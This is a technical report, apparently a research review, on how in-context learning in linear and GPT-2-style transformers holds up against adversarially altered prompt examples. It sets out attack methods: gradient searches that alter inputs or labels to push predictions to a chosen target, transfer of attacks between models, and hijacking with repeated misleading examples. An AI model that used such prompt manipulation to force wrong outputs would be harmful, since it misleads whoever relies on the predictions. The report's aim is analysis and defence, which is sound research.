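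A popular shortcut, called iterative trimming or hard thresholding, alternates between fitting w to the examples it has kept and keeping the examples that fit best. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that first discards the largest labels. It proves that the error in w is at most of order σε log(1/ε) when an attacker alters a small fraction ε of the labels. An earlier analysis of the shortcut gave a bound of order σ√ε, which shrinks more slowly as ε falls. The new guarantee requires at least on the order of d/ε² examples. With one altered label in 40 and d = 20, d/ε² is 32,000, so the guarantee is of little use for the short prompts in the transformer experiments.

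### When inputs and labels are both false

Joint attacks are harder to withstand, and no algorithm can do so without some assumption about the honest inputs. Chen and colleagues give an example with d = 1 in which a fraction ε of inputs equal 1, the rest equal 0, and w is either R or −R. Only the inputs at 1 carry information about w. An attacker who controls another fraction ε can add an equal number of examples at 1 with the opposite label, and no algorithm can then tell which set is honest.

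Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, rule out such cases by assuming that the uncorrupted inputs are not too concentrated in rare, large values in any direction. Normally distributed inputs satisfy this condition. Their idea, similar to least trimmed squares, is to find a large subset of the data and a linear rule that fits it well. They prove that any such rule must also fit the uncorrupted data well.

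Searching for the subset directly is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Klivans and colleagues therefore relax the search into a convex problem using the sum-of-squares technique. This gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for regression with false inputs and labels. If the unaltered labels contain no noise and the altered fraction is below a fixed threshold, the algorithm's error can be made as small as desired with enough data.

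Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, give a method that is closer to what the transformer does. For inputs with identity covariance, the expected value of y x is w. A one-layer linear transformer takes the plain average of this quantity over the examples. Their basic algorithm replaces the plain average with a robust one:

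1. Compute y x for every example and find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would give, accept the average.
3. Otherwise, discard the examples that lie suspiciously far out in that direction and start again.

This works because a few examples cannot move an average far without increasing the variance. To shift the average of 40 vectors by 1 in some direction, a single altered vector must move by 40, which adds about 40 to the variance in that direction. In the usual synthetic task, the variance of unaltered data is about 21. The increase is large, but with 40 examples in 20 dimensions the variance of unaltered data also fluctuates a good deal, so the test would be unreliable on a prompt this short.

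The basic algorithm's error grows with the length of w. A refined version reduces the error to order σε log(1/ε) by using the residuals of an earlier fit. No method can get the error below order σε, however much data it uses.

These guarantees use about d/ε² examples and assume known covariance. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the covariance is unknown, a broad class of efficient algorithms needs on the order of d² examples to get the error well below √ε. These algorithms use the data only through estimated averages, and they include the efficient robust methods known at the time. With unlimited computation, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough. The unknown-covariance case may not matter for the synthetic prompts, because every task has the same covariance and training can build it into the weights.

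### What a transformer would have to compute

To copy any of the residual-based methods, a transformer would have to estimate w, measure how badly each example fits that estimate, cap or drop the worst examples, and fit again. To copy the filtering method, it would instead have to compare each example with the spread of the whole group. Both require a cut-off, which linear attention cannot compute exactly.

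A small change to attention is enough for Huber regression. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, study transformers whose attention replaces softmax with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. They construct a model with L + 1 layers that runs L steps of gradient descent on any convex loss whose derivative is a sum of ReLUs. For a residual r, Huber's cap is such a sum:

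capped r = ReLU(r + c) − ReLU(r − c) − c.

The constant c counts as a third ReLU, so three attention heads (parallel attention operations in one layer) are enough. The application of the theorem to Huber regression is this report's own inference.

The construction shares Huber regression's weakness to unusual inputs. Its guarantee requires a step size small enough for the curvature of the loss, and one input vector with a very large norm can raise the curvature above any level fixed in advance. When Bai and colleagues analyse training, they cap the norm of every column of the prompt before the first layer and after each later one. The cap is there for technical reasons and is set high enough not to affect normal prompts, but a lower cap would limit leverage.

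The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them depends on the training data. Bai and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest loss on enough training prompts will do nearly as well on new prompts from the same distribution as the best model of its size. On clean, noiseless prompts with enough examples, least squares already makes no error, so learning to cap or drop examples doesn't lower the loss, though it can under adversarial training.

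*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) proves that training can produce a filter of this kind, though for classification and in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The version of Mamba it studies combines linear attention with a nonlinear gate that can reduce an example's weight. The training prompts include examples whose inputs have been shifted by outliers. After training, the linear attention gives more weight to examples that share the query's pattern, while the nonlinear gate suppresses those with outliers. This filtering also works on test prompts where the outliers differ in direction, size and number from those in training.

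## Attacks on GPT-2-style transformers and their transfer

The proof that one altered example can control a linear-attention transformer may not extend to a standard softmax transformer, which has the nonlinear parts needed to cap or discard an extreme example. Anwar and colleagues tested whether the attack works on GPT-2-style models trained on the regression task. They also tried attacks built for one model on other models, to see whether the models had learned the same method.

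### Searching for the altered examples

The main model has 8 layers and about 6.4 million parameters. Anwar and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, starting with five-dimensional tasks and adding a dimension every 5,000 steps until d reached 20. Each full prompt held 40 examples.

They took this recipe from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), who found in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that such a model predicts about as well as least squares. Its squared error, divided by d, was 0.0006 on prompts with 40 examples. By the same measure, the formula for a trained one-layer linear transformer gives about 0.34. Because the GPT-2-style model predicts much more accurately, its weaknesses are harder to attribute to a crude learning method.

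No formula gives the altered example for a model like this, so Anwar and colleagues searched for it using gradient descent. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the prompt:

1. Pick k examples at random and set the numbers under attack (inputs, labels or both) to zero.
2. Run the model and measure the squared distance between its output and y_bad.
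3. Calculate how this distance changes with each number under attack, and move each number in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has made 100 moves.

The attacker needs the model's weights for step 3. The step size was 1 for inputs and 100 for labels, which worked best within the 100 moves.

In the main tests α is 1, so y_bad is w_⊥·x_query, where w_⊥ is perpendicular to the true w. Anwar and colleagues write that they rescale w_⊥ to a length of d, which would be 20, but they may have meant √d, since a typical w has a length of about √20, or 4.5. The length affects how hard the targets were to reach. If an attack left an accurate model's answer unchanged, the targeted attack error would be about 40 for a length of √20 and about 420 for a length of 20.

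### Altered inputs and altered labels

Changing the input of one example (a feature attack) was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the target. The targeted attack error was very small when averaged over 1,000 prompts and three models trained from different random starting weights. Changing the label as well helped slightly, mostly when only one example was attacked. Label attacks were weaker and generally had to alter several labels to get close to the target, whereas altering one label is always enough in a one-layer linear transformer.

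The failed search for a suitable label does not prove that GPT-2-style models resist false labels. A suitable label may still exist, and there are reasons to think the search was weak.

If the model's output changes by s for each unit added to a label, one gradient step of size η leaves a fraction 1 − 2ηs² of the gap to the target. The speed of the search depends on s², so a small-step search needs about a hundred times as many steps on an example with a tenth of another's influence. When the attacker changes several numbers at once, their values of s² add up, so attacking more labels would speed up the search even if changing one label were enough to reach the target. A feature attack on one example changes 20 numbers, while a label attack on seven examples changes seven.

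Anwar and colleagues partly made up for this by using a larger step for labels. But one step size can't suit every example, because 100 steps may be too few when an example has little influence, and each step may overshoot when it has a lot.

The gradient search against least squares, described earlier, also did poorly with a single label. It used different settings, so it is not an exact control, but it shows that a similar search can fail even against a method with no resistance to extreme labels.

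Still, GPT-2's design gives a reason to expect some real resistance, although Anwar and colleagues do not discuss it. Before each attention layer, the model applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each column to a standard mean and spread. Each label in these prompts has its own column. As the label grows, it dominates the column, and the rescaling then removes its size. Beyond some point, the other columns receive little more than its sign. A very long input vector also loses its length but keeps its direction, so the attacker can still choose 19 numbers.

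GPT-2 also normalises the last column before reading off the answer, so no prompt can push the output beyond a fixed limit. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, observed such limits, which they call boundary values, in small GPT-2-style models trained on functions of one variable. They suspect that the models memorise the largest and smallest values in their training data. Layer normalisation would impose a limit even without this memorisation, though the limit's size depends on training. The theorem that an attacker can make a linear transformer output any number therefore cannot hold for these models.

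Single-label attacks fell short either because one label's influence levels off too early or because the search missed a label that would have worked. A limit on the output does not explain the shortfall, because single-input attacks reached the same kind of targets. A label is one number, so an attacker could test directly which explanation is right by trying several thousand values and seeing how close the output gets to the target.

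### Longer prompts

Anwar and colleagues also trained separate 8-layer models on prompts with different numbers of examples, then used feature and label attacks on each model at the prompt length it was trained on. Longer prompts could make the model more robust when the attacker altered a fixed number of examples, but length made almost no difference when the attacker altered a fixed share of them.

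This result follows the same pattern as the k/M bound for linear transformers, but the bound does not predict it, because this attack had no size limit and softmax attention may weight the examples unevenly.

Layer normalisation may supply the missing size limit. As for the attention weights, Naim and colleagues found that one head in the last layer of a 12-layer model spread its attention almost evenly over all but the earliest examples. This makes sense for regression, where any uncorrupted example helps to determine w. If attention stays roughly even under attack, each example gets about 1/M of it. Alparslan's tabular experiments showed that attention need not stay even in other tasks.

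The result for a fixed share is only partly reassuring, because a robust method could use the additional surplus information in longer prompts to spot false examples. With d = 20, for example, the breakdown point of least trimmed squares rises from 11/40 (27.5%) to 31/80 (39%) when the prompt grows from 40 examples to 80. The GPT-2-style models showed no comparable gain, which suggests that they don't use the extra examples to check the others.

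Longer prompts may also appear more robust to a fixed number of altered examples partly because the search for an attack becomes less effective. If each example has less influence in a longer prompt, the gradients are smaller and 100 search steps achieve less. Each prompt length had its own model, so the experiment does not show that adding honest examples to a prompt would protect an existing model.

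Li and colleagues prove that models trained on longer contexts are more robust to hijacking by correct examples, and that more hijacking examples make the attack easier. Their attacker controls every example in the test prompt, so a longer prompt helps the attack.

### What a transferred attack can reveal

The second set of experiments uses attacks to compare models. Two models that compute the same function give the same output for every prompt, including altered ones, so an attack that makes one output −10 must do the same to the other. If the outputs differ, the models compute different functions. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the functions are the same, because different functions can agree on some prompts.

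Anwar and colleagues study targeted transfer, where the second model must also produce y_bad. They note that targeted attacks generally transfer less often than attacks meant only to cause an error.

If an attack fails to transfer between two models, they compute different functions, but they may still run the same algorithm with different settings. The earlier four-example prompt, with a query of (1, 1) and a correct answer of 3, shows how much the settings can matter. Both attacks below change the first example and are designed to make one gradient step predict −10. The step size is 1 throughout.

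| Method | Prediction with first label −47 | Prediction with first input (−11.75, −11.75) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | −10 | −10 |
| Two gradient steps | −12.5 | 677 |
| Least squares | −13.3 | −0.14 |

The label attack transfers fairly well, but the feature attack does not transfer at all, even from one step of gradient descent to two. The altered input has such a large norm that the second step overshoots far, while least squares fits a small coefficient in that direction and its prediction hardly changes. The outputs in the last column differ so much that someone who saw only them could reasonably guess they came from three unrelated algorithms.

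### Transfer between transformers

Anwar and colleagues first compared models with the same number of layers and training recipe but different seeds. They attacked one model by altering three inputs, then gave the altered prompts to the others. The attacks transferred well between 3-layer models and between 6-layer models, but progressively worse between larger models. Altering the labels of seven examples gave a similar pattern.

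Next they paired models of different depths, using one randomly chosen source and target for each pair. Attacks transferred more easily among the small and medium-sized models, while attacks on large models transferred poorly to models of every size. The large models are large only relative to the others tested, and the biggest has 16 layers and 12.7 million parameters. Depth had no consistent effect on how well a model withstood attacks built directly for it.

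Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers may learn different algorithms when trained from different seeds. That is possible, but the models may instead run the same algorithm with slightly different step sizes or numbers of steps. In the table above, such a difference changed −10 to 677.

The search may also favour attacks that work on only one model. Three inputs contain 60 numbers, and the attacker needs them to produce just one output, so a vast number of altered prompts would work. The search stops near one that works on the model under attack, without selecting for prompts that also work on other models. An attacker who wanted transfer could search against several models at once, which might succeed even if attacks found on a single model transfer poorly.

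Training rewards accurate answers on ordinary prompts but puts few constraints on how a model responds to a prompt with three very unusual inputs. Two models that are both accurate on ordinary prompts can therefore respond to such a prompt quite differently. Larger models probably have more room to differ in this way, which would explain the effect of size without requiring a different algorithm for each seed.

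### Attacks built for one gradient step

The one-layer linear transformer allows a more definite comparison because its algorithm is known. Anwar and colleagues took the formulas that hijack it exactly and used them to alter prompts for GPT-2-style models. At every depth they tested, the predictions moved far from the correct answer but not to y_bad, the attacker's target.

They conclude that GPT-2-style models trained on this task do not perform a single gradient step, as some earlier work had suggested they do. The conclusion is sound, but the models' accuracy on clean prompts already suggested it, since that accuracy is far better than one gradient step allows. The result is little evidence about whether the models run many steps, because an attack built for one step can fail just as badly against a two-step learner.

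This suggests that an attacker without access to the weights may be able to make the real model predict wrongly by using a simple stand-in model. Forcing a specific wrong answer is harder and requires a stand-in that behaves like the real model on altered prompts.

### Attacks built for least squares

Least squares is a more plausible candidate, since GPT-2-style models come close to it on ordinary prompts. Here, Anwar and colleagues used a different measure, the mean squared difference between the predictions of least squares and a transformer on the same altered prompt. They altered three inputs or seven labels in the prompt by attacking either least squares or the transformer.

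The transformers and least squares disagreed more as α increased and the target moved away from the correct answer. When feature attacks were built on least squares, some of the transformers still made predictions fairly similar to those of least squares, but feature attacks built on the transformers produced much larger disagreements. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

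That reading is reasonable but not certain. The search against least squares used steps of 0.01, while attacks on the transformers' inputs used steps of 1. Although the search took ten times as many steps, it may have ended on less extreme prompts, where the two methods would agree better anyway. Comparing attacks that changed the inputs by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

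For label attacks, the difference between the two directions disappeared except in the models with 12 and 16 layers. The 16-layer model gave odd results in all of these comparisons, and the 2-layer and 12-layer models did in some. All sizes used the same learning rate and number of training steps, which may have suited some less well, although Anwar and colleagues describe the models' accuracy on ordinary prompts as similar. It is therefore risky to infer a smooth trend from the results for the deepest models.

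### Which algorithm the models learn

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer tests are not mechanistic. The tests compare outputs without examining the models' internal calculations, so they can't show whether two models run different kinds of algorithm, run the same one with different parameters, or differ for some other reason.

Gradient descent is a natural guess because it needs only repeated multiplications and additions. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) explains that attention multiplies its inputs together, whereas the exact formula for least squares requires a matrix inverse and therefore division.

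Layer normalisation offers another way to divide, however. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, constructed a two-layer model that uses it to fit a straight line through 50 points by the exact formula, up to a small approximation error. Hagiwara then trained ten models of the same design and checked whether the number each model divided by in its second layer tracked the variance of the inputs, as the construction requires.

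The match was close in only two of the ten runs, with correlations above 0.9. The most accurate model had a correlation of 0.51, so it probably solved the problem some other way. This evidence from inside the models fits Anwar and colleagues' suggestion that the algorithm can vary from run to run. But the runs differed in training data as well as starting weights, and the models were tiny and learned from the least-squares answers themselves. A model with a low correlation in one layer could also have done its division elsewhere.

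Transformers trained on other tasks can also reach equal accuracy through different mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied two-layer transformers that predict the next state in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. One circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and checks what followed them. Another condenses the whole sequence into a summary and uses it to adjust the prediction. In the main experiments, the summary circuit recognised chains from training. Gibson and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model, it can also make optimal predictions for new chains, so two models could be equally accurate on ordinary sequences while using different circuits. Whether this happens in regression is unknown.

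Other studies test whether GPT-2-style models run a standard algorithm. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) used the same 20 dimensions and 40 examples, but confined the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. Least squares works equally well in any subspace. The transformer did well on inputs from the training subspace, but its error rose sharply on inputs from the 10 orthogonal dimensions. Its errors also didn't match those of least squares restricted to the training subspace, so it was not simply running that method and ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

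Failure in new directions shows that a model has not learned least squares as a general procedure, but it may have learned a version that works only on familiar inputs. A one-layer linear transformer would fail in the same way. If the training inputs have no component in a direction, the entries of Q that handle it get no gradient and keep their starting values, but the model would still perform a proper gradient step inside the training subspace.

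Hill and colleagues also report that, once there are more examples than dimensions, least squares is several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer, even on familiar prompts. Without noise, least squares is exact apart from rounding error, so almost any approximate method would be far less accurate.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at this gap in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using tasks with 5 unknowns and 20 examples. As they added layers, error at first fell faster than it does with steps of gradient descent, then levelled off, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The improvement should have continued if each layer carried out another step. They also prove that a single softmax attention layer with one head cannot square a number exactly for every input, which is a basic obstacle to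 running gradient descent precisely.

Their test with larger numbers is the most relevant to hijacking. In a 12-layer model, a tenfold increase in scale multiplied the mean squared error by about 10⁸. With least squares or a fixed number of gradient steps, multiplying every label by ten multiplies every prediction by ten, so the squared error should rise only a hundredfold. Naim and colleagues saw a similar breakdown in their one-variable models. Training on a wider range of values let a model work over a wider range but made it less accurate on small values.

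A hijacker's altered examples often lie well outside the training range, where these models stop behaving like least squares. Attacks designed against least squares would then transfer poorly to a model even if it approximated least squares closely on ordinary prompts.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) goes further and treats Hill and colleagues' results as consistent with memorisation rather than an algorithm. Memorising particular tasks cannot explain how the standard models work, because Garg and colleagues found that they predict accurately for hidden vectors very different from any in training. Both sets of findings are consistent with a learned approximation that works for new tasks but only over a limited range of inputs and labels. Models trained from different seeds could then disagree once an attacker moves an example outside that range.

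## Correct examples that mislead an in-context classifier

Li and colleagues study an attack that, unlike those on regression models, uses only correctly labelled examples. They wanted to explain why it took more true but misleading sentences to make larger versions of the pretrained model GPT-2 give a wrong answer. They released the work as a preprint in February 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Both versions make the same main claims, though the conference abstract mentions "real-world" experiments as well as numerical ones.

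The attack is possible because the task is classification. In noiseless regression, a small enough gradient step on correct examples never moves the estimate further from w. But in classification, an input just across the boundary gets the same label, −1, as one far beyond it. A model that fits the labels by least squares is therefore fitting −1 at a point where w·x is almost zero, which moves its estimate away from w.

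### A classifier with a memory

In Li and colleagues' task, the hidden vector w has length 1 and clusters around a fixed direction β*. They assume the angle between w and β* is always less than 90 degrees. The inputs are standard normal. A trained model can store β* in its weights, much as a language model stores a fact.

This memory is more accurate when the tasks cluster more tightly. In their simulations, Li and colleagues draw the coordinates of w from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.1, then rescale w to length 1. If the variance applies to each coordinate separately, w typically lies about 17 or 18 degrees from β*, and a model that always used β* would classify about 90% of ordinary queries correctly.

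Linear attention alone is not enough to store β*. In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett studied regression with this kind of clustered task and showed that linear attention leaves an error that no choice of weights removes, while adding a linear layer brings the model close to the best possible predictor. The combined model corresponds to one gradient step from a learned starting point. Li and colleagues store β* using a learned matrix in front of the attention layers.

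### Building the misleading example

Any query can be written as x_query = x_⊥ + s w, where x_⊥ is the query's projection onto the decision boundary and s is its signed distance from the boundary. The attacker fills the prompt with k copies of x_⊥, each with the opposite label to the query's.

For example, let w = (1, 0), so the first coordinate decides the label. The query (0.5, 2) has the label +1. Its projection onto the boundary is (0, 2), which the attacker labels −1.

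Strictly speaking, that label is neither correct nor incorrect, because w·x is zero at (0, 2). The attacker could use (−0.001, 2) instead, for which −1 is correct. Li and colleagues define the attack as the limit in which this offset shrinks to zero. Setting such a tiny offset to zero hardly changes a linear transformer's output, because that output is a polynomial in the entries of the prompt.

### Gradient steps from a remembered start

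Ahn and colleagues had shown that an L-layer linear transformer can run L steps of gradient descent starting from zero. Li and colleagues prove that it can start from any vector. In their construction, the matrix in front of the attention layers subtracts the memory's prediction from every label, so the bottom row of the prompt holds the memory's errors. Each layer then reduces those errors by one gradient step.

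This version of attention adds up the examples' contributions without dividing by their number, so repeating an example k times multiplies its contribution by k. The results about the number of copies depend on this choice. If the layers divided by the length of the test prompt, as in the formula at the start of the report, a prompt of a hundred identical examples would have the same effect as a prompt with one.

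Suppose the model starts from v = cβ* and takes L steps of size η. For a query with the label +1, its output on the hijacked prompt is

ŷ = c s (w·β*) − 1 + F (1 + c x_⊥·β*), where F = (1 − η k ‖x_⊥‖²)^L.

F is the fraction of the gap between the memory's prediction and the attacker's label that remains after the L steps. At F = 1 the prompt has no effect, and the formula reduces to the memory's prediction, c β*·x_query. At F = 0 the model fits the hijacking example perfectly and outputs −1 at x_⊥. Its output for the query is then c s (w·β*) − 1, which is negative unless the query lies well away from the boundary.

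In the two-dimensional example, let β* also be (1, 0) and let c = 0.8. The memory alone outputs 0.4 for the query, which has the correct sign. One step with η = 0.05 on a single hijacking example changes v from (0.8, 0) to (0.8, −0.1), and the output falls to 0.2. With three copies of the example, v becomes (0.8, −0.3) and the output is −0.2, so the model gives the wrong class. The attack adds a false dependence on the second coordinate without changing the first coordinate of v, which is the only one that matters for the true rule.

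The labels have no noise, so repeated copies of an example add no information, and an ideal learner would ignore them. Gradient descent updates on each copy as if it were new evidence, which moves the model closer to a full fit.

This attack would not affect a model that ignored its prompt, while a model that fitted the prompt exactly would have F = 0 after a single copy. Robustness here therefore means learning slowly from the prompt, which is a disadvantage when the examples are ordinary and useful.

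### The error bound

To find how fast a trained model learns, Li and colleagues assume that training finds the starting vector and step size with the lowest average squared error on ordinary prompts. They conclude that the best starting vector is a multiple of β* and the best step size is of order 1/(nL), up to logarithmic factors. The multiple is about 0.80, because 0.80 w·x is the linear function closest to sign(w·x) for standard normal inputs.

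With this step size, the error rate under attack is at most

c₁ − c₂ (1 − Θ̃(kd/(nL)))^L.

The symbol Θ̃ means "of this order, ignoring logarithmic factors". The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the distributions of the tasks and of the queries' distances from the boundary. The proof assumes these distances are uniformly distributed. The bracketed expression is F with typical values filled in, since ‖x_⊥‖² is close to d. Besides the effects of k and n, Li and colleagues conclude from the bound that more layers make the attack harder.

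The bound applies when n is at least of order d² and at least of order kd. A separate result shows that the attack hardly raises the error if k is below roughly n/d^(3/2). With d = 20, n = 400 and all constants set to 1, the attack would start to matter at about five copies, and the bound would apply up to about 20.

Setting the hidden constants to 1 also shows how much depth could help. If kd/n = 0.5, F is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two, 0.59 with four and 0.60 with eight. F cannot exceed e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, however many layers the model has.

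These values give rough error rates if we assume that the queries' distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and that the tasks cluster as in the simulations. The memory alone errs on about 6% of queries. Under attack, the error rate is about 33% with one layer and 26% with eight. Halving the number of copies would lower the one-layer model's error rate to about 17%, so the number of copies matters much more than depth in this case.

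Longer training prompts help because they lead the model to use a smaller step size, which gives each example less weight. But the same model would be slow to correct its memory when given a short prompt of examples that aren't misleading.

### Does the step size really shrink that fast?

The claim about depth depends on how the total step, ηL, changes with L, which the Θ̃ notation doesn't show. F rises with L if ηL is the same at every depth, but it can fall if ηL grows with depth.

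In the two-dimensional example with three copies, one step of size 0.05 gave an output of −0.2. Two steps of size 0.025 give −0.11, which is slightly better, while two of size 0.05 give −0.44, which is worse.

The model's behavior on a long, clean prompt gives an estimate of which case applies after training. On such a prompt, the inputs have nearly the same weight, about n, in every direction. Each step multiplies the remaining influence of the memory by 1 − ηn, so L steps leave a share p = (1 − ηn)^L. The best p depends on how far w typically is from β* and how accurately w can be estimated from n examples. Neither depends on the number of layers, so training should produce roughly the same p at every depth.

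The k copies of the hijacking example put a weight of about kd into a single direction, compared with n in a clean prompt. Substituting the step size that gives a chosen p yields

F = (1 − (kd/n)(1 − p^(1/L)))^L.

Li and colleagues do not make this calculation, which reverses their conclusion when kd/n is below 1. The table compares three assumptions about the step size at kd/n = 0.5.

| Layers | F if ηnL = 1 at every depth | F if p = 0.1 at every depth | F if ηn = 1 at every depth |
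|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| unlimited | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0 |

With the task spread used in the simulations and d = 20, p would be about 0.1 for prompts of 1,100 examples. In the middle column, the step size still falls with depth, but more slowly than 1/L. The total, ηnL, rises from 0.90 with one layer to 2.0 with eight and approaches 2.3. This is compatible with the theorem on step sizes, because the increase is logarithmic in n/d and Θ̃ ignores logarithms. But the conclusion that deeper models are more robust follows only if the logarithmic factor hidden by Θ̃ is the same at every depth, which the proof doesn't establish.

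The last column corresponds to a result in regression. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that when every task has the same input covariance and the prompts are very long, one layer is enough to reach the lowest possible error. Deeper models can match it by taking a step of 1/n in every layer, however many layers they have. The model in that paper has no memory, so the result does not cover hijacking. If a classifier learned those steps, though, each extra layer would halve F at kd/n = 0.5. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) also links the benefit of depth in regression to the distribution of the hidden vectors.

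Training may not separate the last two columns clearly. When p = 0.1 is best, replacing the memory completely raises the avoidable squared error by only about 11%. An eight-layer model could therefore use any step size between 0.25/n and 1/n with little effect on its ordinary accuracy but a large effect on F.

The problem seems to arise because Li and colleagues choose the step size by minimising an upper bound on the model's error, not the error itself. One term of the bound is a penalty that keeps growing with ηL, but the true penalty levels off because gradient descent cannot do more than fit the examples fully. Their suggested step of log(n/d)/(2nL) is also too large for one layer when d = 20 and n = 400. It equals 1.5/n, so the single step overshoots by half. This leaves a quarter of the original squared error from the memory, while the proof assumes at most a twentieth.

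The comparison changes again when kd/n is above 1. As copies are added, a one-layer model's F falls linearly and drops below zero, whereas a deep model's F falls exponentially and levels off. For example, if p = 0.5 and kd/n = 2, F is 0 with one layer, 0.17 with two and 0.23 with eight. Depth does protect the memory here, by preventing the model from overshooting. But these attacks are mostly too strong for the theorem, which requires n to be at least of order kd.

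### Equal steps and trained weights

The analysis also assumes that every layer takes a step of the same size. Li and colleagues justify this by proving that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and they conclude that using equal steps loses no generality. This doesn't follow, because two different step sizes could give the same result in either order and still work better than any pair of equal steps.

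Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, study this situation by running gradient descent on least-squares problems with the size of each step learned through training. In a problem with 300 unknowns and 25 steps, the learned sizes zigzagged between large and small, and the error fell much faster than with the best constant step. They explain the pattern with a formula, based on Chebyshev polynomials, for the step sizes that minimize the worst-case error over a range of curvatures.

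For two steps and curvatures between 1 and 9, the best constant step is 0.2, which can leave up to 64% of the initial error. The formula gives steps of about 0.13 and 0.46, which leave at most 47%. Unequal steps help because each can reduce the error in a different part of the range.

The advantage of unequal steps shrinks when the curvatures are nearly equal, as they are in very long prompts. In prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the largest curvature is in theory about 34 times the smallest, so a trained transformer would benefit from using unequal steps. Doing so would slightly weaken the case for robustness, because for a given total step, F is largest when all steps are equal, as long as no step overshoots.

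Li and colleagues also use the same step size in every direction, arguing that the inputs have no preferred direction. However, the tasks do have one. When w stays close to β*, a model has little left to learn along β* and much more at right angles to it, so the best step size may differ between these directions.

A larger gap is that the proof shows a transformer with certain weights runs gradient descent from β*, but not that training finds those weights. Ahn and colleagues' optimality results cover at most two layers. According to *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, von Oswald and colleagues showed that linear transformers can run a variant of gradient descent called GD++. In GD++, the layers also transform the inputs, so the formula for F would no longer hold.

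### Experiments on synthetic prompts

Li and colleagues first tested the theory on a linear model instead of a transformer. They ran one to eight steps of gradient descent, with d set to 15, 20 or 25, and searched a grid for the best starting length and step size. The best step size fell as they added steps or examples. When they applied the chosen settings to hijacked prompts with s = 0.1, runs with more steps classified more queries correctly.

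The falling step size fits the theory, but it fits the first two columns of the table equally well. Telling them apart would require checking whether the step size multiplied by the number of steps stays constant.

They then trained linear transformers of different depths with d = 20 and 10, 20, 30 or 40 examples per prompt. Each model trained for 600,000 steps with 5,000 prompts per step. On ordinary prompts, the models were accurate with very few examples and improved with more, which suggests that they had stored β* and could correct it. Deeper models improved faster and reached higher accuracy.

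Accuracy on hijacked prompts fell as the attacker added copies. Deeper models stayed more accurate, and models trained on longer prompts lost accuracy more slowly. GPT-2-style transformers, trained on the same task with 8 attention heads per layer, also lost accuracy under attack, and the deeper ones again did better. This is evidence that the effect isn't limited to linear attention, though the gradient-descent formula does not apply to softmax models.

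These experiments support the claim that depth helped in the models tested. They support the explanation less strongly, because they fall outside the range that the theory covers. The theory requires n to be of order d², which is about 400 examples when d = 20, ten times as many as in the longest training prompts. At n = 40, two copies of the hijacking example are enough to make kd/n equal to 1. Most of the stronger attacks would therefore fall in the region where depth helps by preventing overshoot, even if depth does harm in the region that the theorem covers.

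The constants are also not close to 1. For one layer, d = 20 and n = 40, the best step size is about 0.22/n, because forty examples add little to such a good memory. A proper test would use several hundred examples per prompt and few enough copies to keep kd/n below 1. The theorem predicts that deeper models would still do better in that setting, while the calculation with a constant p predicts that they would do worse.

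### Distance from the boundary

In another experiment on linear transformers, Li and colleagues reduced s from 0.8 to 0.1, which moves the query closer to the hijacking example, and accuracy fell considerably. They take this as a sign that the model captures real interference, in which misleading context has a stronger effect the more it resembles the question.

Part of the fall in accuracy would occur even without the attack, because close to the boundary even a small difference between w and β* can put the query on the wrong side. With the task spread described earlier, the memory alone would classify about 99% of queries correctly at s = 0.8 but only about 62% at s = 0.1. The fair measure of the attack is the drop in accuracy from these baselines.

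The formula predicts that queries near the boundary are easier to flip. At s = 0.8, F has to fall to about 0.4 before a typical query changes class, while at s = 0.1 it only has to fall to about 0.92. With the best one-layer step for n = 40, a single copy reduces F to about 0.90, which is low enough to flip a typical query at s = 0.1.

### Why accuracy stops at 50%

As the number of copies grew, the linear transformers' accuracy levelled off at 50%. Li and colleagues describe this as random classification and consider it consistent with context hijacking, but their formula predicts a different result.

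When F reaches zero at s = 0.1, the output for a query with the label +1 is about −0.92. The model should then misclassify every such query and, by symmetry, every query with the label −1, so accuracy should fall to zero. If the attacker adds so many copies that the steps overshoot badly, F becomes very large in magnitude, and its sign depends on the number of layers. Models with an odd number of layers should then be wrong nearly every time, and models with an even number should be right nearly every time.

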